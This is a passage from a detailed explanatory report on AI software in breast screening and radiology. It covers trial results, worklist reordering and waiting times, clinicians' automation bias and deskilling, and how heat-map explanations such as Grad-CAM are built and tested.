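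The value of the improvement therefore depends on which extra cancers the radiologists found. Among the first 80,033 women, they found 184 invasive cancers with the software and 165 without, and 60 carcinomas in situ compared with 38. Some of the carcinomas in situ would never have caused harm. But the software group later had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond 2 cm or were otherwise more advanced (38 against 48). These counts are small, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive, but the differences favor the software.

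### Why fewer readings found more cancers

A second reading of low-scoring examinations adds little because they contain so few cancers. In MASAI, readers found 36 cancers in the 36,815 single-read examinations. A second reader usually adds about 10%, which would have been three or four more. The true number could be higher, because cancers with low scores may be unusually hard to see, but even three times as many would be far fewer than the 41 more cancers found in the software group than in the comparison group.

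Those extra cancers probably came from examinations on which readers had more help. The marks showed suspicious regions, and the score indicated how likely a cancer was. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence readers, and expected radiologists to recall women more readily when they knew that cancer was common among similar examinations and less readily when they knew it was rare. MASAI cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the marks, because readers had both.

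Readers did not simply follow the software's suggestions. They recalled 189 of the 490 women with scores in the highest 1%, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. A low score is more worrying because it may make the only reader less careful. Lång and colleagues also warn that good trial results could encourage over-reliance with time.

The results may not carry over to other programmes. All the reading took place at one centre, on images from one make of machine, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced. The software has also changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version MASAI used with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave 87.1% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10, and the newer one gave 93.5% that score. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of these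 cancers that depend on a single reader, from 12.9% to 6.5%. It would not help women with interval cancers, more than half of whom scored below 10 with either version.

### The German alert and the readers who chose their software

PRAIM, the German study, kept two readers for every examination, so it did not test single reading. It does show how software can find cancers that readers overlook. Its two groups had detection rates of 6.7 and 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and most of that difference could have come from the safety-net alert.

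In the supported group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough to trigger an alert. Radiologists saw the alert on just over half of them, presumably because they had already marked most of the others as suspicious. The alerts they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the group.

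Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in saying that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. Another radiologist read each examination independently and may have noticed some of them. No one yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because cancers in those women will show up only in the two to three years of follow-up.

The study's main weakness was that radiologists chose when to use the software. This was more serious because they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Vara's viewer had a separate tab for examinations tagged normal, and some radiologists worked through that tab and then switched to their ordinary viewer for the rest. They switched because consensus meetings ran more smoothly when everyone had annotated the images in the same program, and because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together.

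As a result, easy examinations were more common in the supported group, where 59.4% had the "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the comparison group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the supported group and 6.0 in the comparison group. The published rates of 6.7 and 5.7 are estimates from a model that adjusts for the tag and the radiologists who read each examination. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to make this adjustment, and they tested several methods on simulated data before choosing one. A check with a placebo in place of the software found almost no effect, as expected.

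The adjustment is reasonable and corrects a bias against the software, but it can't correct for anything the model leaves out, such as a radiologist switching viewers because an image looked difficult. MASAI avoided this problem by randomising both the women and the radiologists, who rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations they would read.

### Why neither study tests removing the last reader

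The one remaining reader in MASAI found 36 cancers in examinations that had scored below 10. If the programme had left examinations scoring 1 to 7 unread, as the Córdoba trial did, it would have missed six of those cancers, or 2.5% of all the cancers found in the software group. That may be acceptable in order to avoid 30,464 readings. But MASAI's interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 comes from a programme in which someone did read those examinations, so it doesn't directly measure the rate in a programme in which nobody does.

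The single reader also acted on information the software did not have. Of the 440 women whom radiologists recalled from the single-read group, 114 had reported a symptom such as a lump.

When Eisemann and colleagues modelled rule-out with PRAIM's data, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, with 15.0% fewer recalls and 56.7% fewer readings. The calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found despite the "normal" tag, but it cannot account for those the radiologists also missed.

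### Waiting times in a reordered queue

Reordering the queue changes when a clinician reads an examination. A delay of a few hours makes little difference in breast screening, but it can affect whether treatment still helps a patient with bleeding in the brain.

Take a department with one radiologist, who can read 10 examinations an hour on average. Examinations arrive at random, 9 an hour on average, and reading times vary according to an exponential distribution, which means many short readings and a few long ones. The load is 9/10, or 0.9. If she reads them in order of arrival, queueing theory gives the average wait before she opens an examination:

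average wait = load ÷ (capacity − arrivals) = 0.9 ÷ (10 − 9) = 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes

She has some time to spare overall, but examinations arrive in bunches and a queue builds up.

Now suppose that software flags 20% of the examinations. The radiologist finishes the one she is reading, then takes any flagged examination before the others. Two quantities determine the waits. The first, *r*, is the average time a new examination waits for her to finish her current reading. She is busy 90% of the time, and a reading in progress has 6 minutes left on average, so *r* is 5.4 minutes. The second, *f*, is the load from flagged examinations alone, which is 20% of 0.9, or 0.18.

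flagged examinations: *r* ÷ (1 − *f*) = 5.4 ÷ 0.82 = 6.6 minutes

all others: *r* ÷ [(1 − *f*) × (1 − load)] = 5.4 ÷ (0.82 × 0.1) = 66 minutes

The average over all patients is still 54 minutes. Reordering adds no reading capacity, so any time it saves flagged patients is added to the other patients' waits.

The formulas change slightly if the radiologist interrupts her reading for a flagged case, a distinction set out in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025). In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA assume that she interrupts her reading, because the designers of many triage products expect it. In the example, flagged patients would then wait about 1 minute and the others about 67 minutes.

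The more examinations the software flags, the longer the rest wait:

| Share flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (order of arrival) | – | 54 minutes |
| 20% | 7 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 40% | 8 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 193 minutes |

The last row resembles the five-hospital NHS trial, in which the chest X-ray software flagged four-fifths of X-rays and the investigators suggested giving the rest a lower priority. In a department as busy as this one, patients with unflagged X-rays would wait over three hours. With 3 arrivals an hour instead of 9, the order hardly matters, because the average wait is under 3 minutes when X-rays are read in order of arrival.

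### Urgent cases at the back of the queue

An urgent case that the software misses waits with the normal ones. To find the average wait of patients with the disease, Thompson and colleagues combine the two groups:

average wait with disease = sensitivity × flagged wait + (1 − sensitivity) × unflagged wait

In one of their examples, the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, and 10% of patients have the disease. It flags about 19% of examinations, so the waits of 7 minutes for flagged examinations and 66 minutes for the rest apply fairly well. Patients with the disease then wait 9.5 minutes on average, down from 54, but the one in 20 whom the software misses waits 66 minutes.

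The improved average is weak evidence that reordering is safe, because almost any software would produce it. The average wait across all patients stays at 54 minutes, so patients with the disease wait less on average whenever the software flags a larger share of them than of patients in general. Software that flagged only half of the urgent cases would still cut their average wait to 36 minutes. To find out whether missed patients come to harm, a hospital has to look at their waits separately.

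Twelve extra minutes may not sound like much, but some patients wait far longer than average. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays with arrival and reporting times from a university hospital in Hamburg. Their software looked for eight findings and put pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, first. These are the times from X-ray to report for patients with a pneumothorax:

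| Order of reading | Average, minutes | Longest, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 | 890 |
| Reordered, software misses 18% | 36 | 1,178 |
| Reordered, software misses 5% | 37 | 1,293 |
| Reordered, software misses 18%, with a limit on waiting | 39 | 979 |
| Reordered by perfect software | 30 | 320 |

Making the software more sensitive did not shorten the longest wait. It left fewer patients with a pneumothorax at the back of the queue, but it also raised more false alarms, and those X-rays went ahead of them. It worked better to limit the wait by moving any X-ray to the front after a set time, regardless of the software's result. This added 3 minutes to the average wait for patients with a pneumothorax. The longest wait is an unreliable measure because it depends on a single simulated patient, but the limit adds little delay and does not require anyone to know which cases the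 software has missed.

Software can also delay an urgent case without making a mistake. *A Quantitative Framework* describes a queue with two programs, one for blocked arteries in the brain and one for a type of bleeding around it. Every scan that neither program flags goes to the back, including those of patients with other emergencies. These patients are not counted as misses in the programs' published sensitivity.

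### Delays measured in hospitals

There are few good measurements from hospitals. In *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*, Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2023) found 16 adequately validated studies among nearly 43,000 records. Only three put the software into a clinical pathway, and none of those explored the full consequences.

*Advanced machine learning in action* describes an early 2017 trial in which software moved 94 of 347 routine head CT scans to the urgent list. Radiologists interpreted the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 minutes (about eight and a half hours) for routine scans. They confirmed bleeding in 60 of the 94 upgraded scans. The paper reports a sensitivity of 70%, so about 26 patients with bleeding must have stayed on the routine list. Those patients would have been on that list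 without the software too, and the medians do not show whether the reordering made them wait longer, or by how much.

The benefit of reordering a queue with AI depends on how well the department already orders its work. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found that radiologists opened flagged head CTs sooner for inpatients and outpatients, but not significantly sooner for emergency patients, whose scans were probably near the front already. But the existing order can be poor. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study of 848 cases in Wales, clinicians had assigned 6 of 40 cancers to the routine pathway, where the median wait at the slowest site was 26 working days. The software flagged all 40. Although the reordering was only simulated, and a perfect result on 40 cancers is compatible with a true miss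 rate of up to about 7%, patients facing a five-week wait could benefit substantially.

Other studies report quicker results without isolating the cause. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites one in which the time to a report fell from 67 to 59 minutes. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the hospital introduced report templates along with the reordered worklist, so it is unclear which change saved time.

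LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five NHS trusts, isolated the effect of reordering the queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by general practices. Radiologists could see the software's findings on every X-ray, but the software moved suspicious ones up the queue only on randomly chosen days. The median time to a report was 34.1 hours on those days and 47.0 hours on the others. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with reordering and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the time to a CT scan did not change either.

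Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days, so the saving would have been hard to notice even if all of it had carried over. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to report flagged X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In their earlier, smaller study, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days.

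The trial also provides a rare estimate of how often radiologists catch cancers that the software misses in everyday practice. Of the 558 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, 55 had X-rays that the software had classed as normal. Radiologists reported an abnormality in 22 of these 55 (40%), and those patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days, compared with 177 days for the 33 whose X-rays radiologists also called normal. The 40% catch rate is approximate because some of the 33 cancers may have been invisible on the X-ray, and radiologists may have reported something other than the cancer in some of the 22.

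## Why clinicians follow wrong results

Some of the lung cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed in LungIMPACT were probably invisible on the X-ray. But clinicians can also miss a visible tumour because they trust the software's result, a tendency called automation bias.

Mosier and colleagues, who named automation bias, divided it into two kinds of error (recounted in Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*). A person makes an error of commission when she gives up a correct judgement because the machine's result contradicts it, and an error of omission when she misses something the machine failed to flag.

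*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiologist who makes an error of commission in one case and an error of omission in another. In the first, she notices faint spikes at the edge of a lesion, which suggest cancer, but reports the lesion as likely benign because the software gave it a low score. In the second, the software marks nothing, and she signs the report quickly and misses a small mass. A false "normal" mostly causes errors of omission. It causes an error of commission only if the reader had already noticed something and dismissed it because of the label.

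Readers seem better at resisting false alarms, which give them something to examine. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial of 54,991 women, radiologists at consensus meetings recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the first group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the second, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. This suggests that the radiologists gave the software's flags too little weight.

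Inexperienced readers are more easily misled by false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some with harmless variations that the software had marked as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with its marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

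### Anchoring on the result

Anchoring means fixing on early information and adjusting too little when later evidence conflicts with it. In pre-screening, that information is often the software's label, which a radiologist may see in the worklist before opening the images.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this, from Cologne. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The investigators made 12 of the next 40 wrong on purpose.

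| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures do not measure how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice. The software was simulated, and 30% of its suggestions in the main set were wrong. In Córdoba, by comparison, the investigators knew of a cancer in about one in 1,800 of the examinations the software cleared. It is hard to know which way the simulation's high error rate biases the result. Frequent errors may have made the radiologists suspicious, in which case the experiment understates how much they would trust software that had been right for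 months.

The experiment also had no readings without software, a limit reported in Diagnostic Imaging, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm of wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer. Inexperienced radiologists differed significantly from the others in following suggestions that were too high, the opposite of a false "normal".

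AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later study from Milan that used subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and then with AI, without knowing that the investigators had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

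People may anchor on a colleague's opinion as readily as on a computer's. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans gave all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate under either label. This suggests that distrusting computers would not be enough to protect a reader, and it is one reason to hide the first reader's opinion from the second in ordinary double reading.

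In a simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half the estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% with right estimates to 48% with wrong ones. The accuracy of residents in their last two years barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%).

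The cases were written descriptions without images, so the residents did not have to find anything themselves, and the junior residents' drop must have come from how they judged the findings they were given. The senior residents' resistance is less reassuring than it looks, because an estimate that is off by 40 points is easy to spot when someone else has already described the lesion. The senior residents did spot the errors, and their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 for correct estimates to 1 for wrong ones, while the junior residents' fell only from 4 to 3.

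*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study in which 13 family physicians interviewed virtual patients in 260 difficult consultations. In some of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three answers 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave a diagnosis matching its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the suggestion, compared with 38.8% if they could not.

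This comparison is useful because it accounts for the mistakes physicians would have made anyway. Only the 17-point difference can be due to the display, and the study was too small to rule out chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Training in how AI works does not seem to be enough to stop clinicians from following wrong results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had received such training.

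Anchoring can also work in the clinician's favour. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents rated mammograms alone and, four weeks later, reconsidered their own ratings with AI output on the screen. They changed only 9.7% of 2,230 ratings. Their detection of what two experts considered suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, though some of the gain may have come from looking a second time.

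### Reduced search where nothing is flagged

Anchoring affects how a reader judges what she sees. Software can also affect whether she sees it.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without software and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial product that marked suspicious regions. The investigators had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without the software and 39% with it.

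This comes close to measuring the catch rate directly, and it includes the unaided reading that the Cologne experiment lacked. The readers' eyes also came to rest slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues concluded readers searched less when the software had not marked the right area. Correct results from the software did not change how readers looked at the images.

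Reduced search probably explains only part of the drop in detection, because the rate of fixations fell by about 6% while the share of cancers found fell by 45%. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

Readers may also have become less willing to recall patients. On 14 normal cases that the software had wrongly marked, they raised fewer false alarms with the marks than without them, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on their own, but only two did so with the software, and the low scores may have reassured them.

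The experiment was small and used one vendor's product, and every reader did the unaided round first. The readers had little experience with AI, and 40 of the 60 cases were cancers, a far higher proportion than in any screening programme. The results are good evidence that readers depend on the software's marks, but the size of the drop may differ elsewhere.

Looking less at unmarked areas does no harm when the software is right. In an earlier eye-tracking study led by Gommers, radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately while spending more time on the regions it flagged and less on the rest of the breast (AuntMinnie, *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*). In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane mentions a study, published a week after Taib's, in which AI brought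 general radiologists' detection rates closer to those of breast specialists.

Both results can be true because software misses are rare. Suppose the software misses 5% of cancers, and relying on it lowers readers' sensitivity for those cancers by 32 percentage points. Their overall sensitivity falls by only 1.6 points (5% of 32), and a small improvement on the other 95% of cancers would more than make up for that. A trial that reports only overall detection can therefore show a clear benefit even when clinicians become much worse at catching the software's misses.

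An average can also hide differences between readers. Roy and colleagues summarise a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of older computer-aided detection software. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers.

### Rare disease and vigilance

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that false negatives rise as prevalence falls. He doubted that sorting examinations would help readers much with this. If software removed half the examinations from a North American programme, prevalence among the rest would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

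Sorting changes the cancer rate much more among the examinations that the software labels normal. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, one in 143 had cancer before sorting. After sorting, the rate was one in 61 among examinations labelled "needs reading" and about one in 1,700 among those labelled "normal". Radiologists who read the normal examinations as a batch, as some did in PRAIM, are looking for cancer in a group where it is about twelve times rarer than before sorting.

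In MASAI, single readers found one cancer in about every 5,000 examinations that scored 1 to 7. At the Norwegian median of 25 seconds a reading, a radiologist who read only these examinations would find about one cancer every 35 hours.

Radiologists also learn from experience that disagreeing with the software rarely leads to a cancer diagnosis. In PRAIM, only about one in 400 of the examinations that radiologists sent to consensus despite the "normal" tag led to one. In the rest, questioning the tag caused extra work and possibly an unnecessary recall.

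A reader can reasonably want stronger evidence before recalling a woman with a low score, since a faint shadow is then more likely to be harmless. But a low score doesn't justify looking for shadows less carefully. If the reader searches less carefully, the programme still pays for a reading but gets little protection from it.

Nobody has measured this effect well for software-sorted screening. Reader studies need many cancers to produce a result in a reasonable time, and two-thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' set had cancer. Readers who know that cancer is common in a test are likely to be more alert than on an ordinary working day, so such studies may overstate the catch rate in practice.

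### Loss of skill

Anchoring and reduced search affect clinicians while they are using the software. Over the longer term, clinicians who rely on it may also lose the ability to work without it.

The main evidence that clinicians lose skill when they rely on AI comes from a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy. Investigators compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after software that highlights possible polyps on the video became routine. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so the drop could also reflect other differences between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

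A Norwegian trial has since tested for deskilling and found none. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the investigators took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

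| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors performed about as well once the software was removed as they had before using it. They had neither lost skill nor kept the gains they made with the software.

The Norwegian trial weakens the case for skill loss but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Each doctor did between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with the software, which may be too few for habits to change. The outcome also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had stopped noticing the smallest growths. This matters because, in an Italian-led randomised trial that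 Sánchez describes, much of the software's benefit was in adenomas of 5 mm or less.

Trainees may even benefit from computer-aided detection software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with and without it. Those who had trained with it later had better results, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

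None of these studies covers people who read mammograms or X-rays, whose skills could decline for a different reason. Under rule-out, radiologists see only the examinations that the software did not clear, which were 36% of the total in Córdoba, so they get less practice at recognising normal breasts. Any loss of skill would matter most when the software fails. Vara's safeguard for its rule-out product is to return a site to having radiologists read every examination, which works only if they can still read as well as before.

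### Cases that are hard for both

Some cases are hard for anyone, so even an attentive reader who has not seen the software's result will miss many of the cancers it misses. In the primary care simulation, physicians who could not see the assistant's wrong suggestion still made a diagnosis that matched it in 38.8% of consultations.

The Córdoba trial gives a rough idea of how strong this overlap is in mammography. Of the 11 known cancers that the software cleared there, 10 had caught the attention of only one of the two standard readers. Suppose instead that these cancers had been no harder than others and that each radiologist independently found 85% of all cancers. The share of the detected cancers that only one of them noticed would then have been:

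(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (1 − 0.15²) = 26%

The actual share was 91%, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap, even with only 11 cancers. Under the same assumptions, a share of 91% would mean each radiologist found about 17% of such cancers. That estimate is very imprecise, but it is far below 85%.

The errors of software and human readers overlap only partly. The readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment found 71% of what the software missed when they worked alone, although the investigators had selected those cases. In the mammography study with 95 cancers, software and human readers tended to miss different types of lesion.

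A good reader can still be a poor check on the software. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer, 800 of the cancers are plain and 200 are faint, and a reader finds 95% of the plain ones and 45% of the faint ones. Her overall sensitivity is 85%. The software misses 50 of the cancers, and 40 of those are faint, the kind she misses more than half the time.

| Type of cancer | Number | Reader finds | Software misses | Reader finds among those misses |
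|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 800 | 760 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Faint | 200 | 90 | 40 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 50 | 27.5 (55%) |

The clinician catches only 55% of the cancers the software misses, even if she reads every case with full attention and never sees the software's result. She catches 85% of cancers overall. Her rate is much lower for the software's misses because four-fifths of them are faint, compared with one-fifth of all cancers.

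A second reader of the same ability would help less than one might expect. If each reader independently caught 85% of the software's misses, together they would find 98%. In this example they find only 76%, because both struggle with the faint ones.

Automation bias lowers the catch rate further. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, seeing the software's result reduced detection from 71% to 39%. The same proportional reduction would lower the single reader's catch rate from 55% to about 30%. In the earlier batch of 10,000 women, the software missed 3.5 cancers. A programme that assumed a catch rate of 85% would expect about 0.5 of these to remain undetected, but at a catch rate of 30%, about 2.4 would.

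## What explanations show and whether they help clinicians reject errors

A common proposal for countering automation bias is to have the software explain its outputs. A radiologist who could see why the software had tagged an examination "normal" might notice a bad reason and look again. This can work only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the model's output. The explanation also has to look different when the software is wrong, and the radiologist has to notice the difference.

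Researchers have seldom tested whether explanations help clinicians reject errors. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging software. Of these, 33 explicitly measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, but only six explicitly tested whether explanations stopped them from accepting wrong results.

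### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

A heat map is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. Ud Din and colleagues found Grad-CAM more often than any other method. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model (*Grad-CAM*, 2016).

Such a network applies learned filters to the image, layer by layer. The last of these layers produces a set of feature maps, each a coarse grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives every feature map a weight:

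αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here *y* is the network's score for a class such as "malignant", Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and *Z* is the number of cells in the grid. The derivative is the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose slightly. The weight is therefore the average effect of the feature map on the score. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

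heat map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four cells. One responds to spiky edges and has a weight of 0.5. The other responds to smooth fatty tissue and has a weight of −0.2, so such tissue lowers the malignancy score.

| Cell | Spiky edges | Fatty tissue | Weighted total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
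| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 2 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 0 |

The viewer enlarges this grid and lays it over the image, so the top left corner glows. The radiologist learns where the influential region is, but not that its spiky edges made it influential.

The grid is also coarse. It had 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe, and in a later test on mammograms each cell was about 6 mm wide, far larger than a speck of calcium. Replacing negative totals with zero removes the evidence against cancer, which is the evidence that would explain a "normal" result. Selvaraju and colleagues did this deliberately because they wanted to locate the object the network had identified.

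Other methods also produce heat maps. Occlusion blurs one small window of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Integrated Gradients starts from a black image, changes it gradually into the real one, and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way.

### Testing whether a heat map is faithful

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful heat map as one that identifies every region with a substantial influence on the output and no others. Researchers have no correct map to compare with, so they rely on indirect tests.

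The simplest test of a saliency map is whether its hottest point falls on the tumour. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) applied this test to three networks, using 1,345 mammographic views of cancers that radiologists had outlined. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on or within 5 mm of the tumour in 58% of views of less dense breasts, but in only 44% of views of dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see.

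Much of that gap came from the mix of cancers. Calcifications made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in other breasts, and heat maps locate calcifications less well than masses. When Jaheen adjusted for such differences, the gap shrank from 14 to 8 percentage points, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Whatever the reason, women with dense breasts would still get worse maps. The study used digitised film and research models, so the percentages may not apply to commercial products.

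A heat map can miss the tumour because the mapping method is poor or because the network relied on something else. In the second case, the map correctly shows a fault in the network. A radiologist who sees a red patch away from the tumour cannot tell which has happened, so researchers need tests of heat maps that do not depend on where the tumour is.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers and made the heat map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task, and that two methods both passed once the task was redesigned. Passing the test therefore does not show which method is more faithful.

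Removal tests check the map against the network's behaviour. The investigator deletes the hottest pixels and records how far the score falls, then does the same with the coldest. If the map is faithful, deleting the hottest pixels should lower the score more. Painting pixels black can distort the result because the network was not trained on mammograms with black patches. Newer versions of the test therefore fill the gaps using neighbouring pixels.

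In Jaheen's study, the heat maps passed this test in 94% to 99% of views, even though their hottest points often missed the tumour. Jaheen also filled in the tumour itself and compared the fall in score with the effect of filling in other regions of the same shape. The networks relied less on the tumour when the breast was dense, so part of the problem seems to come from the networks themselves.

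### Marked regions, past cases and named findings

The marks that mammography products draw on an image show where the software found something, but not what made it suspicious. A developer can test whether the score depends on the marked region by filling it in with surrounding tissue and running the software again.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians rated a box around the finding, together with a written report, above the other explanations for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But across the methods tested, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses.

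Software can also show past cases that resemble the new one. Whether these cases faithfully explain the model's output depends on how the software selects them. ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples learned in training, so those examples contribute to the output. If a separate program searches for similar images after the model has produced its score, those images may not have affected the score. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if a particular case had been missing from the training data. Developers can check the estimate by retraining the model without that case.

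Explanations of the image itself may help radiologists more than examples do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists who saw explanations based on features of the image were more accurate than those who saw typical examples. The first group was also more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is right.

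A concept bottleneck model first predicts findings that a radiologist would recognise, such as a spiky edge or a cluster of calcifications, and then calculates its result from those findings. Anyone can inspect the second step by changing a finding and seeing how the result changes. The first step can be as opaque as any other network, but the radiologist can check its output by looking for the findings herself.

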